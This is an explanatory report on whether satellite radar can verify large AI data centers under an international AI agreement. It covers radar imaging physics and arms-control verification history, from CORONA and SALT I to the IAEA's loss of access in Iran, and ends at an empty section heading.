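# Can satellite radar verify large AI data centers? What it can confirm and what it cannot see

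## How radar satellites make images, and what verification asks of them

An AI data center is a building, or more often a campus of buildings, full of specialized chips that train and run AI models. A treaty on AI might limit the size of these sites or require states to report them. If a state declared that it had built a large data center at a certain place, or that it had built none, the other parties would want to check the claim without going inside. They could use satellites, but ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from microwave echoes, needs neither, which makes it a candidate for monitoring sites all year round.

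### What a verifier wants to know

Verification, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) define it in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, means that states can detect when another party breaks an agreement. Ideally the warning is reliable and comes early, before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. They also assume an opponent who hides things, which is a stiffer test than confirming the word of a partner who cooperates. In arms control, a state's own remote sensors, satellites above all, go by the name of national technical means. They need no permission from the country under observation. (Wasil and colleagues use the term more widely and put whistleblowers and customs records under it as well.)

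Verification is much easier when the other side has declared the facility, meaning reported it under the agreement, because the verifier then knows where to point the satellite and what should be there. An undeclared facility could be anywhere in the country, so the verifier has to find it before identifying it.

It also depends on whether the fact in dispute concerns the building and its equipment, such as floor area, stage of construction or power capacity (the most power a site can use), or the workload its chips run. The same hall can hold very different workloads. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, counts a site as an AI data center if it runs hardware specialized for AI, whether its users experiment on models, train them or deploy them. Wasil and colleagues list unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs (the long computations that produce models)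 as separate violations.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a directory entry updated in September 2026, illustrates the gap. It lists the Nebraska site with an estimated 237 megawatts (MW) of IT power, meaning power for the computers alone, and computing capacity equal to about 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Those estimates are based on satellite images, regulatory filings and data about chips. The entry identifies the hardware's user only as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

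Much of a data center's supporting equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can image it. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organization in Washington, describes what the parts look like. The data halls, which hold the racks of servers, are usually the largest buildings around, with flat and often pale roofs. A warehouse can have the same footprint, but it has only trucks and loading areas around its edges. Cooling towers appear as clusters of large circular fans, several feet across, and chillers as boxes, sometimes with a grid of smaller fans on top. Backup generators, mostly diesel, appear as rows of thin rectangles along the walls. A substation, which lowers the voltage of grid power for the site, looks in the United States like an open gray lot with transformers and metal frames. In China,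 according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a rectangular building often covers the substation, which can then be identified only by the cables coming out. Some sites also have gas turbines. Large campuses are also easier to identify because of their size. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI's Stargate Abilene campus in Texas needs more land than 450 soccer fields. FAS limits its guidance to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may sit in ordinary city buildings without these visible features.

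FAS drew up this list using optical imagery, which records reflected sunlight, and found that a resolution of 50 cm was enough for most of it. The list and the 50 cm figure may not apply to radar, because radar forms images quite differently.

### How the radar forms an image

Radar satellites are well established. In *A Tutorial on Synthetic Aperture Radar*, Moreira, Prats-Iraola and colleagues (2013) counted more than 15 synthetic aperture radar (SAR) systems in orbit, and companies such as ICEYE, Capella Space and Umbra have since launched constellations of small radar satellites.

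A radar satellite provides its own illumination. Its antenna sends short pulses of microwaves toward the ground, off to one side of the orbit, and records the part that scatters back. The strength of an echo sets the brightness of a pixel, and its delay gives the distance to the object. If the echo arrives after a time ΔT, the object is cΔT/2 away, where c is the speed of light and the 2 accounts for the trip out and back. The antenna has to point sideways because, if it pointed straight down, echoes from spots equally far to the left and right of the track would return at the same moment and land in the same pixel, as ICEYE's manual page *A Simple Form of Radar Imaging* explains.

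The radar distinguishes near objects from far ones by timing their echoes, but the length of the pulse limits how finely it can separate them. In ICEYE's example, a pulse lasting a millionth of a second is 300 m long and can separate two objects only if their distances from the radar differ by at least 150 m. To separate closer objects, the radar sweeps each pulse through a range of frequencies with bandwidth B, and processing then compresses the long echo to an effective duration of about 1/B.

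Separating objects along the flight path is harder. The beam from a real antenna of length L covers a stretch of ground about λR/L wide, where λ is the wavelength and R the distance, and the echoes from all objects within that stretch return together. According to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, a satellite using a wavelength of about 5 cm would need an antenna about 4,250 m long to achieve a resolution of 10 m.

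Carl Wiley, an engineer at Goodyear Aircraft, found the way round this in 1952. Meyer (2025) recounts his idea in *Spaceborne Synthetic Aperture Radar*, a chapter of a NASA handbook. At any instant, the Doppler effect raises the frequency of echoes from points ahead of the radar and lowers the frequency of echoes from points behind it, by an amount that depends on how far ahead or behind they lie. Analysing the frequencies can therefore sort the echoes by position along the track, much more finely than the beam alone could.

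While an object is in the beam, the radar keeps sending pulses and records the strength and phase of each echo. Phase is the point in its cycle at which the wave returns, and it is extremely sensitive to distance. At a wavelength of 3.1 cm, moving an object about 1.6 cm farther away lengthens the round trip by one wavelength and shifts the phase by a full cycle. As the satellite passes, its distance from the object changes, so the phase changes from echo to echo in a pattern that is different for every position on the ground. Using an accurate record of the satellite's track, a computer calculates the pattern for one position, removes it from the echoes and adds them together. Echoes from that position then reinforce one another, while echoes from elsewhere are out of step and mostly cancel. The computer repeats this for every position in the scene. The resulting image is as sharp as one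 from an antenna as long as the stretch of orbit over which the radar collected the echoes. That stretch is called the synthetic aperture.

### How sharp the image is

Resolution is the smallest separation at which two objects appear as two. It has a separate formula for each direction. Across the track, the ground range resolution is

c / (2B sin θ)

where θ is the incidence angle, the angle between the beam and the vertical. The factor c/2B is the resolution along the slanting line of sight, and dividing by sin θ projects it onto the ground. A bandwidth of 300 MHz gives 0.5 m along the line of sight, which becomes 1 m on the ground at an incidence angle of 30° and 0.58 m at 60°. The height of the satellite does not enter. As Meyer points out, the ground resolution improves as the beam tilts farther from the vertical, whereas for most cameras it gets worse.

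Along the track, the azimuth resolution is

λR / (2vt)

where v is the satellite's speed and t the time for which it collects echoes from the object, so that vt is the length of the synthetic aperture. This is the form in which Vattulainen, Lotti and colleagues (2026) give it in *Assessment of Spaceborne SAR Micro-Motion Measurement for Vibration-Based SHM*, a study that tested satellite radar on vibrating targets.

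The imaging mode determines how long t can be. In stripmap mode the antenna keeps a fixed direction and the beam sweeps along a continuous strip of ground. An object stays in view only while the satellite travels one beam width, λR/L. Substituting this for vt in the formula cancels both the wavelength and the distance, leaving L/2. A 5 m antenna can therefore resolve no finer than about 2.5 m in this mode. In spotlight mode the satellite steers the beam to stay on one area. The longer exposure gives finer resolution, as Berizzi, Martorella and Giusti explain in *SAR Processing*, but the satellite doesn't image the ground on either side in the meantime.

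The German satellite TerraSAR-X illustrates the trade-off between resolution and coverage. Meyer lists its stripmap images at 3 m resolution over frames of 50 by 30 km, and its spotlight images at resolutions from 0.2 by 1 m to 1.7 by 3.5 m over frames 3 to 10 km across. A verifier would therefore use stripmap to search for undeclared sites and spotlight to examine a site whose position is already known. The highest-resolution commercial images are all spotlight images, which the American company Umbra offers at resolutions from 1 m to 16 cm.

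One Umbra image makes a good check on the azimuth formula. A satellite of the company took it over Glasgow on May 16, 2024, and Clemente, Vattulainen and colleagues analyzed it in *Micro-motion extraction from land and maritime targets with spaceborne SAR*. They give a radar frequency of 9.6 GHz, which corresponds to a wavelength of 3.12 cm, and an aperture time of 16.4 seconds. Assume a slant range of 700 km and a speed of 7.5 km/s, both reasonable for a low orbit. The satellite then travels 123 km while it collects echoes, and the azimuth resolution comes to

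0.0312 × 700,000 / (2 × 7,500 × 16.4) ≈ 0.089 m

or about 9 cm, the figure that Clemente and colleagues report. The answer is not very sensitive to the assumed distance: 600 km would give 7.6 cm and 800 km about 10 cm. In range the same image resolves only 0.73 m, roughly eight times coarser. "Nine-centimeter radar" can thus be a flattering description, because the smallest patch of ground that such an image can distinguish is a long thin rectangle.

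### Why a radar image does not read like a photograph

Even at a resolution where a photograph would be easy to interpret, a radar image takes training to read. The most obvious difference is the grain. A perfectly even meadow comes out speckled with light and dark pixels, and a better instrument would not cure this. In Meyer's example a resolution cell about 10 m on a side contains thousands of small scatterers (stalks, stones, clods), and their echoes happen to add in step in one cell and out of step in the next. The brightness I of a cell then follows an exponential distribution,

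p(I) = (1/σ) exp(−I/σ)

where σ is the true average brightness of the surface. It follows that about 63% of the cells on a uniform surface come out darker than average, and nearly one in ten comes out at less than a tenth of the average. Analysts reduce speckle by averaging several versions of the image, each made from part of the data, and they pay for it in resolution. An object only a cell or two across, perhaps a single cooling fan, would presumably be hard to tell from the grain unless it were much brighter than its surroundings.

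Buildings also appear in the wrong place in radar images. The radar positions everything by its distance from the satellite, and the top of a wall facing the satellite is closer than the bottom. The top therefore appears in front of the bottom, and the building seems to lean toward the satellite, an effect called layover. In built-up areas, echoes from the ground, walls and roofs can merge into a single bright patch, according to *Image Interpretation*, Umbra's guide for its customers. The beam can't reach the ground on the far side of the building, so the image shows a black shadow there, which always points away from the satellite regardless of where the sun is.

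For a flat-roofed hall of height h viewed at incidence angle θ, layover shifts the near edge of the roof toward the satellite by h/tan θ, and the shadow behind the hall is h tan θ long. A hall 20 m high at an incidence angle of 45° produces 20 m of layover and 20 m of shadow. At 30° the layover grows to 35 m and the shadow shrinks to 12 m, so changing the angle reduces one effect but increases the other. Data center operators tend to put generators and chillers close along the walls. Echoes from equipment on the near side would mix with those from the wall and roof, and equipment on the far side could be hidden in the shadow. This is an inference from geometry, not a result from tests on a data center. The standard remedy, which Meyer recommends for terrain, is to take images from more than one direction.

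Brightness in a radar image depends mostly on shape, texture and material, rather than on color and sunlight as in a photograph. A smooth surface looks dark because it reflects the beam away from the satellite, as a mirror would. Alaska Satellite Facility's *Introduction to SAR* counts a surface as smooth if its bumps are smaller than 1/32 of the wavelength. That is about a millimeter in the X-band, the range of wavelengths from 2.4 to 3.8 cm that most high-resolution radar satellites use. A sheet-metal roof that is brilliant white in a photograph might therefore be nearly black in an X-band image. The brightest echoes come from corners, such as where a wall meets the ground, because the beam bounces off both surfaces and heads straight back to the satellite. Metal objects with many right angles do the same on a smaller scale, so a substation full of steel frames and transformer boxes should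 stand out strongly. The echo also depends on how squarely a building lines up with the satellite's flight direction, so the same hall can look bright from one orbit and dull from another even if nothing on the ground has changed. The image shows only the outside of the building, since radar waves do not pass through a metal roof.

Moving objects also appear in the wrong place. The processing treats the scene as stationary, so a moving object's Doppler shift displaces it along the satellite's track in the image. Vattulainen and colleagues give the error as the object's speed toward or away from the radar, multiplied by R/v, and show a ship that appears well away from its wake. At the distance and speed in the Glasgow example, a truck driving toward the radar at 5 m/s would appear about 470 m from its road, far enough to put it outside a construction site. Vibrating machinery causes a much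 fainter effect of the same kind, which researchers have begun to use to detect running engines.

### Comparing two radar images

Comparing two images is often more useful to a verifier than studying one. A SAR image contains phase as well as brightness, so an analyst can make the comparison in two ways. Preiss and Stacy (2006), of Australia's defense research organization, describe both in *Coherent Change Detection*. Incoherent change detection compares only brightness, and a new building or newly parked truck shows up as a lighter or darker patch. Coherent change detection also compares phase. For each small patch, it computes the coherence of the two images, a number between 0 (no relation) and 1 (a perfect match). If someone drives across a gravel yard between the two passes, the brightness of the gravel may hardly change. But the tires shift the stones by an appreciable fraction of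 a wavelength, which changes how their echoes add up and lowers the coherence.

The method can detect very slight disturbances of the ground. Preiss and Stacy flew an X-band radar on an aircraft over farmland twice, about 12 minutes apart, and the coherence map showed faint tracks that they thought sheep might have made. But the method also detects disturbances from wind, rain and growing plants, and Meyer warns that coherent methods tend to overestimate change badly.

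In another trial, Preiss and Stacy broke up strips of ground with a rotary hoe and compared images taken 24 hours apart. At a false-alarm rate of one in 20, coherence alone detected the hoed ground with a probability of only 0.23. Brightness alone did better, at 0.42, presumably because a day of ordinary weather had already destroyed much of the coherence between the two images. A statistic that combined brightness and phase reached 0.71. In another scene, with only two hours between passes, brightness missed the hoed ground completely, while the methods that used phase found it. Both tests used fields and a radar on an aircraft. The paved and graveled yards of a data center should keep their coherence longer than farmland does, but a busy building site would lose it almost everywhere at once, and the map would then show little more than that people are at work.

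Coherent comparison also requires both images to be taken from nearly the same position in space. The satellite has to return to the same track, so fewer pairs of images are usable than when comparing brightness.

Radar interferometry (InSAR) uses the same phase difference to measure how far the surface has moved toward or away from the satellite. It works only where the small scatterers have kept their arrangement, whereas coherent change detection finds places where that arrangement has changed. A movement d along the line of sight changes the phase by 4πd/λ, so a full cycle corresponds to movement of half a wavelength. On NASA's map of Okmok, a volcano in the Aleutian Islands, each cycle of color represents 2.8 cm of ground movement, half the radar's 5.6 cm wavelength. Measuring fractions of a cycle gives an accuracy between millimeters and centimeters. In principle, InSAR could measure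 how a new data hall settles into the ground under its own weight. It cannot track rapid changes because, as Vattulainen and colleagues note, the two images are typically taken days or more apart.

### Radar beside optical and thermal sensors

The other relevant sensor is thermal infrared, which records the heat that surfaces give off. Wasil and colleagues call infrared particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because large numbers of chips produce heat that is difficult to mask. Like a camera, a thermal sensor is passive, meaning it depends on energy from natural sources, which NASA's *USGEO SNWG SAR Tutorial* (2023) lists as the sun, the Earth and other hot bodies. It works at night, but not through cloud. Radar works through cloud but records neither color nor temperature, so an X-band image can show the metal housing of a chiller but does not directly measure how warm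 it is.

| Sensor | Light needed | Cloud | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | Daylight | Blocks the view | Reflected sunlight |
| Thermal infrared | None | Blocks the view | Heat given off by surfaces |
| Radar (SAR) | None; supplies its own microwaves | Little effect | Strength, delay and phase of echoes |

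## What arms-control history shows about optical and radar satellites

States have checked arms treaties from orbit since 1972, mostly by counting missile launchers in optical images. Radar satellites came into use late, and much of what they did is still secret. The record is still useful because, in a few cases, people later entered a building that satellites had photographed and found out what it was.

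### Cameras, cloud and SALT I

The United States began photographing the Soviet Union from orbit in August 1960 with CORONA, a series of satellites that dropped their film back to Earth in capsules. A volume of declassified CIA records (1995) describes the results. The first successful mission covered more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined, and analysts found 64 airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites in its pictures. The first camera had a resolution of about 12 m, and by 1967 the last version had reached 1.5 m. CORONA eventually photographed every Soviet launching complex for medium-range, intermediate-range and intercontinental missiles. Analysts could also rule out suspect locations when the pictures showed nothing there.

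Cloud was the main obstacle. It often hid 40 to 50% of the scene on the first films, according to The Space Review's *Dark Clouds*. That range applies to the early missions, not to the whole CORONA program. The early satellites carried only about 20 pounds of film each, so every cloudy frame used film that could have shown a missile site.

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran American spy satellites, responded by building a second set of satellites just to look at the weather. The first one to work reached orbit in August 1962. Ground controllers used its cloud pictures to decide whether CORONA's camera should run as programmed or wait for a better chance. If the target was important enough, they usually ran the camera despite the clouds and hoped for a gap. By 1965, according to Hall's (2001) *A History of the Military Polar Orbiting Meteorological Satellite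 Program*, two weather satellites normally crossed the Soviet Union each day, one at about 7 a.m. and one at about 11 a.m. The weather satellites saved film, but CORONA still could not photograph a place that stayed under cloud. Digital satellites use no film, so a cloudy pass now delays a verifier instead of wasting film.

Treaties came to depend on these cameras in 1972. On May 26, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defenses against missiles, and the Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. The negotiators had looked for ways to verify an agreement without entering the other side's territory, according to a State Department text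 in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, and they settled on national technical means.

In the Interim Agreement, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to use deliberate concealment that would impede verification. According to the text reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *SALT I*, the concealment ban did not require changes to current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

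Negotiators also chose what to limit based on what a camera could see. A missile silo is a fixed hole in the ground with a heavy lid, roads and fences, and it takes many months to dig, so satellites could count silos quite reliably. The Interim Agreement set no limit on the warheads inside a missile's nose, which satellites could not count.

Even so, the two governments were soon arguing about things they could both see. In 1973 the United States noticed silos of an unfamiliar design being built at Soviet missile fields. If they were for missiles, they broke the agreement. The Soviet Union said they were hardened posts for launch-control crews. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative advocacy group that was arguing for a harder line, lists the episode among alleged Soviet violations in *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*. After the United States gathered more intelligence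 and the two sides discussed the silos in the Standing Consultative Commission, which handled such complaints under SALT I, the State Department concluded in 1978 that they did serve launch control.

The Soviet Union also complained about the large prefabricated shelters that the US Air Force had put over its Minuteman silos while working on them. The United States said the shelters kept the weather off, and in 1977 it cut their size by about half. But a satellite image can't show whether a roof is meant to keep off rain or to hide what is under it.

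### Radar arrives late

When the United States signed SALT I, it had no operational satellite that could make radar images, although it had flown an experimental one more than seven years earlier. The NRO launched QUILL, the first satellite to carry a synthetic aperture radar, on December 21, 1964. Charlston (2011), in a history written for the agency, describes a cautious project in which engineers took a radar designed for a reconnaissance aircraft, removed parts it would not need in space and mounted it in the same type of upper stage that carried CORONA's cameras. *The First Imaging Radar Satellite* (Butterworth, 2004) gives the radar's transmitter frequency as 9,600 MHz, the same frequency that the Umbra satellite used to image Glasgow in 2024.

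QUILL's antenna was 15 feet long and fixed to the side of the spacecraft, so the radar worked in what is now called stripmap mode. The film returned from orbit had an azimuth (along-track) resolution of 7.5 feet (2.3 m), the theoretical best for that antenna. Resolution across the track was much coarser, at 45 feet along the line of sight and about 75 feet (23 m) on the ground. The ground figure is larger because the antenna pointed 55° below the horizontal, giving an incidence angle of roughly 35°, and 45 / sin 35° is 78 feet. The coarser resolution did not trouble David Bradburn, the program manager, because shorter pulses would fix it in a later satellite. He wanted to know whether the synthetic aperture would work from orbit and whether the atmosphere would spoil it.

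Computers in 1964 were not powerful enough to form the image, so QUILL recorded its radar echoes as lines on photographic film. Technicians on the ground then shone laser light through the film and a set of lenses, which did the necessary calculations optically. QUILL also radioed its echoes to ground stations as it collected them, and the pictures made from the radio signal were only slightly worse than those from the recovered film.

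In 14 passes, the radar covered more than 100,000 square miles of ordinary towns and countryside in the United States and produced useful images of nearly 80% of that area. The flight directly tested radar's main advantage, which is that it works in bad weather. Weather had no apparent effect except in one small area of intense rainstorms, where the underlying features were still visible. Lockheed, which built the spacecraft, judged that conditions over most of the targets were too poor for a camera or an infrared sensor.

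The evaluators found that QUILL's standard prints were good for orientation but too poor for detailed study of a target, partly because copying had blurred them. Charlston writes that QUILL's resolution was almost three times better than the early CORONA cameras', but this can only be true along the satellite's track. Across the track, QUILL's resolution was 75 feet, nearly twice as coarse as the first CORONA camera's 40 feet.

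The NRO never flew a second QUILL, though it had one ready. Charlston, working from the agency's files and from interviews, attributes this mainly to a lack of customers. The Strategic Air Command liked the idea of assessing bomb damage through cloud after a nuclear strike, but intelligence analysts were used to photographs, and critics inside the program thought the narrow strip and low resolution made radar useless for both search and surveillance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ups and Downs of Space Radars* (2009) gives another reason, a fear that beaming radar signals at the Soviet Union would provoke it to interfere with American satellites in general. Both explanations could be true, and the National Reconnaissance Office's *Quill* confirms that diplomatic worries at least shaped the mission. The radar imaged only American targets, partly to avoid protests about illuminating other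 countries' territory, which commercial radar satellites now do routinely all over the world.

Cloud remained a problem over the Soviet Union. "The weather in the Soviet Union is crappy all the time," one defense official of the 1970s told the magazine, and getting a picture of a particular target could take years. By then officials were deciding how to add radar. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter, wanted to put it on the same satellites as the optical cameras, so that a satellite could switch to radar whenever cloud covered its target. Carter sided instead with Harold Brown, his defense secretary, who wanted separate satellites. Brown argued that one failed launch would then not destroy both sensors, and that a radar satellite could observe Ukraine while an optical one was over China.

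The result was Lacrosse, later renamed Onyx, which the space shuttle carried into orbit on December 2, 1988. Its images had a resolution of 5 to 10 feet (1.5 to 3 m). Because the shuttle had to launch from Florida, the satellite's orbit reached only 57° north and south latitude, and its view ended about 100 miles north of Moscow. It could not see the naval bases around the Kola Peninsula or six Soviet intercontinental missile sites. The United States partly made up for this in March 1991 with a second satellite, whose orbit reached 68°.

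Little is public about how Lacrosse was used in treaty verification. According to the magazine, its images helped the United States monitor movements of the SS-20, a truck-mounted missile, and other Soviet military activity at night. The Soviet Union was then destroying its SS-20s under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, so the images would have been relevant to compliance. The article does not connect them to any treaty judgment, and the treaties refer to national technical means without naming a sensor. Secrecy would also have limited the images' use. According to the National Reconnaissance Office's *Approval to Declassify "Fact of" QUILL as Radar Imager*, the director of national intelligence approved declassifying the bare fact of the agency's radar reconnaissance only in April 2008. Until then, American officials could hardly have shown a Lacrosse image in a public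 dispute.

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, explicitly covered radar. It let member states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory and limited how sharp each sensor's images could be. Optical cameras could resolve 30 cm, enough to tell a tank from a truck, while infrared scanners could resolve 50 cm and SAR 3 m. The treaty also set a practical test for the radar limit: two corner reflectors (metal targets that return a strong echo) had to stand at least 5 m apart before the image could separate them. Radar at that resolution would clearly show a data hall but could not distinguish individual fans several feet across. The negotiators apparently accepted using radar to confirm the presence of large objects in bad weather and leaving identification to the cameras. The United States left the treaty in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021.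 By then, companies were selling radar images sharper than the treaty had allowed.

### What treaties added to the satellites

Arms-control negotiators dealt with the limits of satellites by requiring the other side to display what it had, by agreeing on what to assume about what satellites could not see, and eventually by sending inspectors.

The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The ban covered the Soviet Union's truck-mounted SS-20 but not its SS-25, another truck-mounted missile with a range outside those limits. This made the ban harder to verify. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, and the Soviets kept the SS-25 in garages with sliding roofs, so an American analyst looking at a closed garage could not tell which missile was inside.

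The treaty required each side to open the garages on request. Up to six times a year, either side could name one of the other's bases for such longer-range mobile missiles. Within six hours, the other side had to open the roofs of all the launcher shelters there and drive the missiles out into plain view. It had to leave the roofs open and the missiles out until 12 hours after the request. The right lasted three years, or less if a treaty on strategic arms replaced it sooner.

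So the display might last only about six hours. A satellite had to pass over the base in that time, and one with a camera also needed daylight and a clear sky, neither of which was assured in a Russian winter. A radar satellite would have needed only to pass overhead. This is an inference from the treaty's timetable, since nothing public indicates that Lacrosse ever imaged such a display. At a resolution of 1.5 to 3 m, it could presumably have counted the vehicles, but a camera would have been better for distinguishing types of missile.

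The treaty provided for on-site inspections as well as open roofs. American and Soviet inspectors visited declared bases to check the initial counts, watched the missiles being destroyed, and returned at short notice to confirm that closed bases had stayed closed. American inspectors also lived outside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what came through its gate, because the plant assembled the SS-25 and had earlier assembled the SS-20. In *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, Halsted, a former arms-control official, credits inspection with much of the treaty's public support in the United States and observes that many Americans took verification to mean inspection.

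Counting rules were an easier remedy. By the late 1970s one missile could carry several warheads, and satellite images could not show how many were inside. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never brought into force, therefore assigned a number of warheads to each missile type. The American Trident C-4, a submarine-launched missile, counted as carrying seven, the most it had released in flight tests, regardless of how many a particular missile actually carried. Each side could check these numbers because it monitored the other's tests.

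Inspections later let the parties count more exactly. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each side declared the number of warheads on its deployed missiles. Inspectors could then choose a missile at a base and count the objects on its front end, which the host could cover. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year and required regular data exchanges and a unique identifying number for every missile and bomber. It also repeated the 1972 promises on interference and concealment.

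Even with inspections, monitoring had gaps. When the Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed START, the 1991 treaty that preceded New START, it agreed with the intelligence agencies that they could monitor most of the treaty well, but warned that confidence would be less than high in some areas.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, with no successor. American and Russian satellites can still count silos, but neither side has the right to look inside them anymore. The treaty's ban on hiding things from satellites also expired.

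### Structures that everyone could see

Two governments can argue for years about a structure even when satellite images leave no doubt that it exists. The best-known example is the radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed each side to build new radars for early warning of missile attack only along the edge of its territory and facing outward. A radar placed inland could help direct a nationwide missile defense, which the treaty was meant to prevent.

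In July 1983 an American satellite detected a new radar in the Soviet taiga, far from the border. It was about ten stories high, and analysts concluded it had been under construction for several years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*. The United States had been photographing the Soviet Union from space for 23 years by then, but it had still missed the early construction of a building this large.

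Once the station was found, its location was clear, and so was the direction of its antenna face, which pointed northeast across thousands of kilometers of Soviet territory. Judged by location and orientation alone, it broke the rule. But the treaty exempted radars that track objects in space, and the Soviet Union maintained that this was one of them. Pictures of the unfinished radar could not settle how its operators would use it. The Soviets let a group of American congressmen walk through the buildings in 1987, but the argument continued until October 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the station was an open violation of the treaty.

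In that case the suspicion was right, and confirming it took six years. The case also shows that verification depends on how a rule is worded. Satellites could check the terms on location and direction well, but the exception for purpose let the Soviet Union make an argument that satellite evidence could not refute.

In 1998 American intelligence agencies were watching a large excavation in a mountainside at Kumchang-ri, North Korea, northwest of the Yongbyon nuclear center. They feared it would house a reactor or a plutonium-extraction plant, in breach of a 1994 agreement that had frozen North Korea's plutonium program. Satellite images showed tunneling on a scale that was hard to explain innocently, but they could not show what was at the end of the tunnels. When people later inspected the site, it contained neither a reactor nor an extraction plant.

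North Korea agreed to a visit after months of negotiation. Around the same time, the United States announced more food aid, which it said was not a payment. An American team inspected the site in May 1999 and found a large, unfinished and mostly empty tunnel complex. The State Department reported that the site contained no reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or under construction, and that its layout was unsuitable for the kind of reactor North Korea had built at Yongbyon. It added that the site could in principle support a nuclear facility after substantial changes. A second team found nothing new a year later. Nobody outside North Korea has established what the tunnels were for. The first visit came nine months after the first public reports, so skeptics could wonder whether North Korea had moved something out, though a half-built reactor would have been difficult to remove without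 trace.

A government that treated every suspicious structure as a violation would have been right about Krasnoyarsk and wrong about Kumchang-ri, although the satellite images would have looked convincing in both cases.

### The IAEA and the loss of access in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has the most experience combining satellite images with site visits. It buys mostly optical images from commercial providers. Its analysts compare the buildings at a site with the country's declaration, look for new construction and help inspectors plan where to go.

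In Syria, the IAEA combined images with samples from the site to assess a building at Dair Alzour that Israel bombed in September 2007. Syria said it had been an ordinary military site. The images suggested a reactor, because the building was the right size for one and had a matching supply of cooling water. Inspectors who visited in June 2008 found uranium particles that Syria could not explain, which made the case for a reactor much stronger. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

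The International Atomic Energy Agency has relied on images alone in North Korea since the country expelled its inspectors in 2009. It infers whether the reactor at Yongbyon is running from signs such as the discharge of cooling water, and one might hope to monitor a data center in a similar way. In its reports, the agency regularly warns that it cannot confirm such findings without access.

IAEA inspectors have less access to Iran's nuclear sites than they did before June 2025. Until then, they often visited its enrichment plants and measured the uranium there. On June 13 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites, and on June 22 the United States struck the three main nuclear sites, Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed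 in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared that agreement void in November.

Satellite images remained available throughout and showed craters over the underground plant at Fordow, wrecked buildings at Natanz and blocked tunnel entrances at Isfahan. But Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said after the American strikes that nobody was in a position to assess the damage underground at Fordow. The images also could not show where Iran's enriched uranium was. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, on the day the bombing began. That amount would fit in a few containers, each small enough to carry in a car. By November 2025 the agency was reporting that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the stockpile, so even if inspectors returned, they could no longer rely on an unbroken record to account for it.

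By the end of February 2026, the IAEA had seen satellite images of regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored enriched uranium, and of activity at Natanz and Fordow. It reported that without access it still could not confirm what the activity was for. Commercial images from the preceding weeks showed new roofs over damaged buildings at Natanz and Isfahan, which hid the wreckage from optical satellites.

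Radar would have helped with only some of this. It could have shown craters, vehicles and roofs appearing, even through cloud and at night. It would not have helped answer the agency's central question of how much uranium is at each location, because cloud and darkness were not what made that hard to determine.

### From missiles to data centers

Large data centers are in some ways easier to monitor than the targets described so far. A campus of several hundred megawatts stays in place, takes a year or more to build and needs a substation, whereas a silo lid is a few meters across and SS-20 missiles were mobile. Krasnoyarsk shows that an undeclared site can be missed, but the Americans missed it when satellites were scarce and returned their film in capsules. Far more imaging satellites are overhead today.

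The legal provisions of SALT I would also transfer fairly well. Parties to an AI agreement could promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and not to hide things from them. The exemption for current construction practices would need more care. Data centers have roofs for good reasons, as do many substations in China, so a clause copied from 1972 would leave the existing covers in place. A rule that kept cooling equipment and transformers in the open would help a verifier more than a general ban on deliberate concealment, because parties could dispute whether concealment was deliberate.

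The INF Treaty required roofs to be opened on request, which worked because a missile is recognizable once it is outdoors. The same measure would achieve less at a data center, because satellites would find it much harder to distinguish a rack of AI servers from a rack of ordinary ones. Opening the roof would also expose the equipment to rain.

A counting rule looks more promising. SALT II counted each missile as carrying the most warheads its type had ever released in a test. An agreement could similarly count each data center as having the most computing its power supply could support with the best chips available at the time. Satellites might then help verify this if they can estimate power capacity well enough. The rule would be unfair to some operators because it would overcount their computing, just as SALT II overcounted the warheads on any submarine whose Trident missiles carried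 fewer than seven each. The Trident count could stay fixed as long as nobody tested the missile with more warheads, but the data center count would need regular revision because new generations of chips can do more computing with the same electricity.

Even a good counting rule would limit only capacity. That was nearly enough for missiles, because missiles have one purpose, the danger grows with their number, and an inspector who lifts the cover can count them. It would be less adequate for AI, because a computation isn't an object that can be counted this way. Operators can switch the same chips from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model without moving anything, spread the job over several sites, and delete the result or copy it elsewhere when they have finished. Arms-control inspectors never had to count computations, so arms control offers no precedent for doing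 it from above.

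## How often each kind of satellite can see a site

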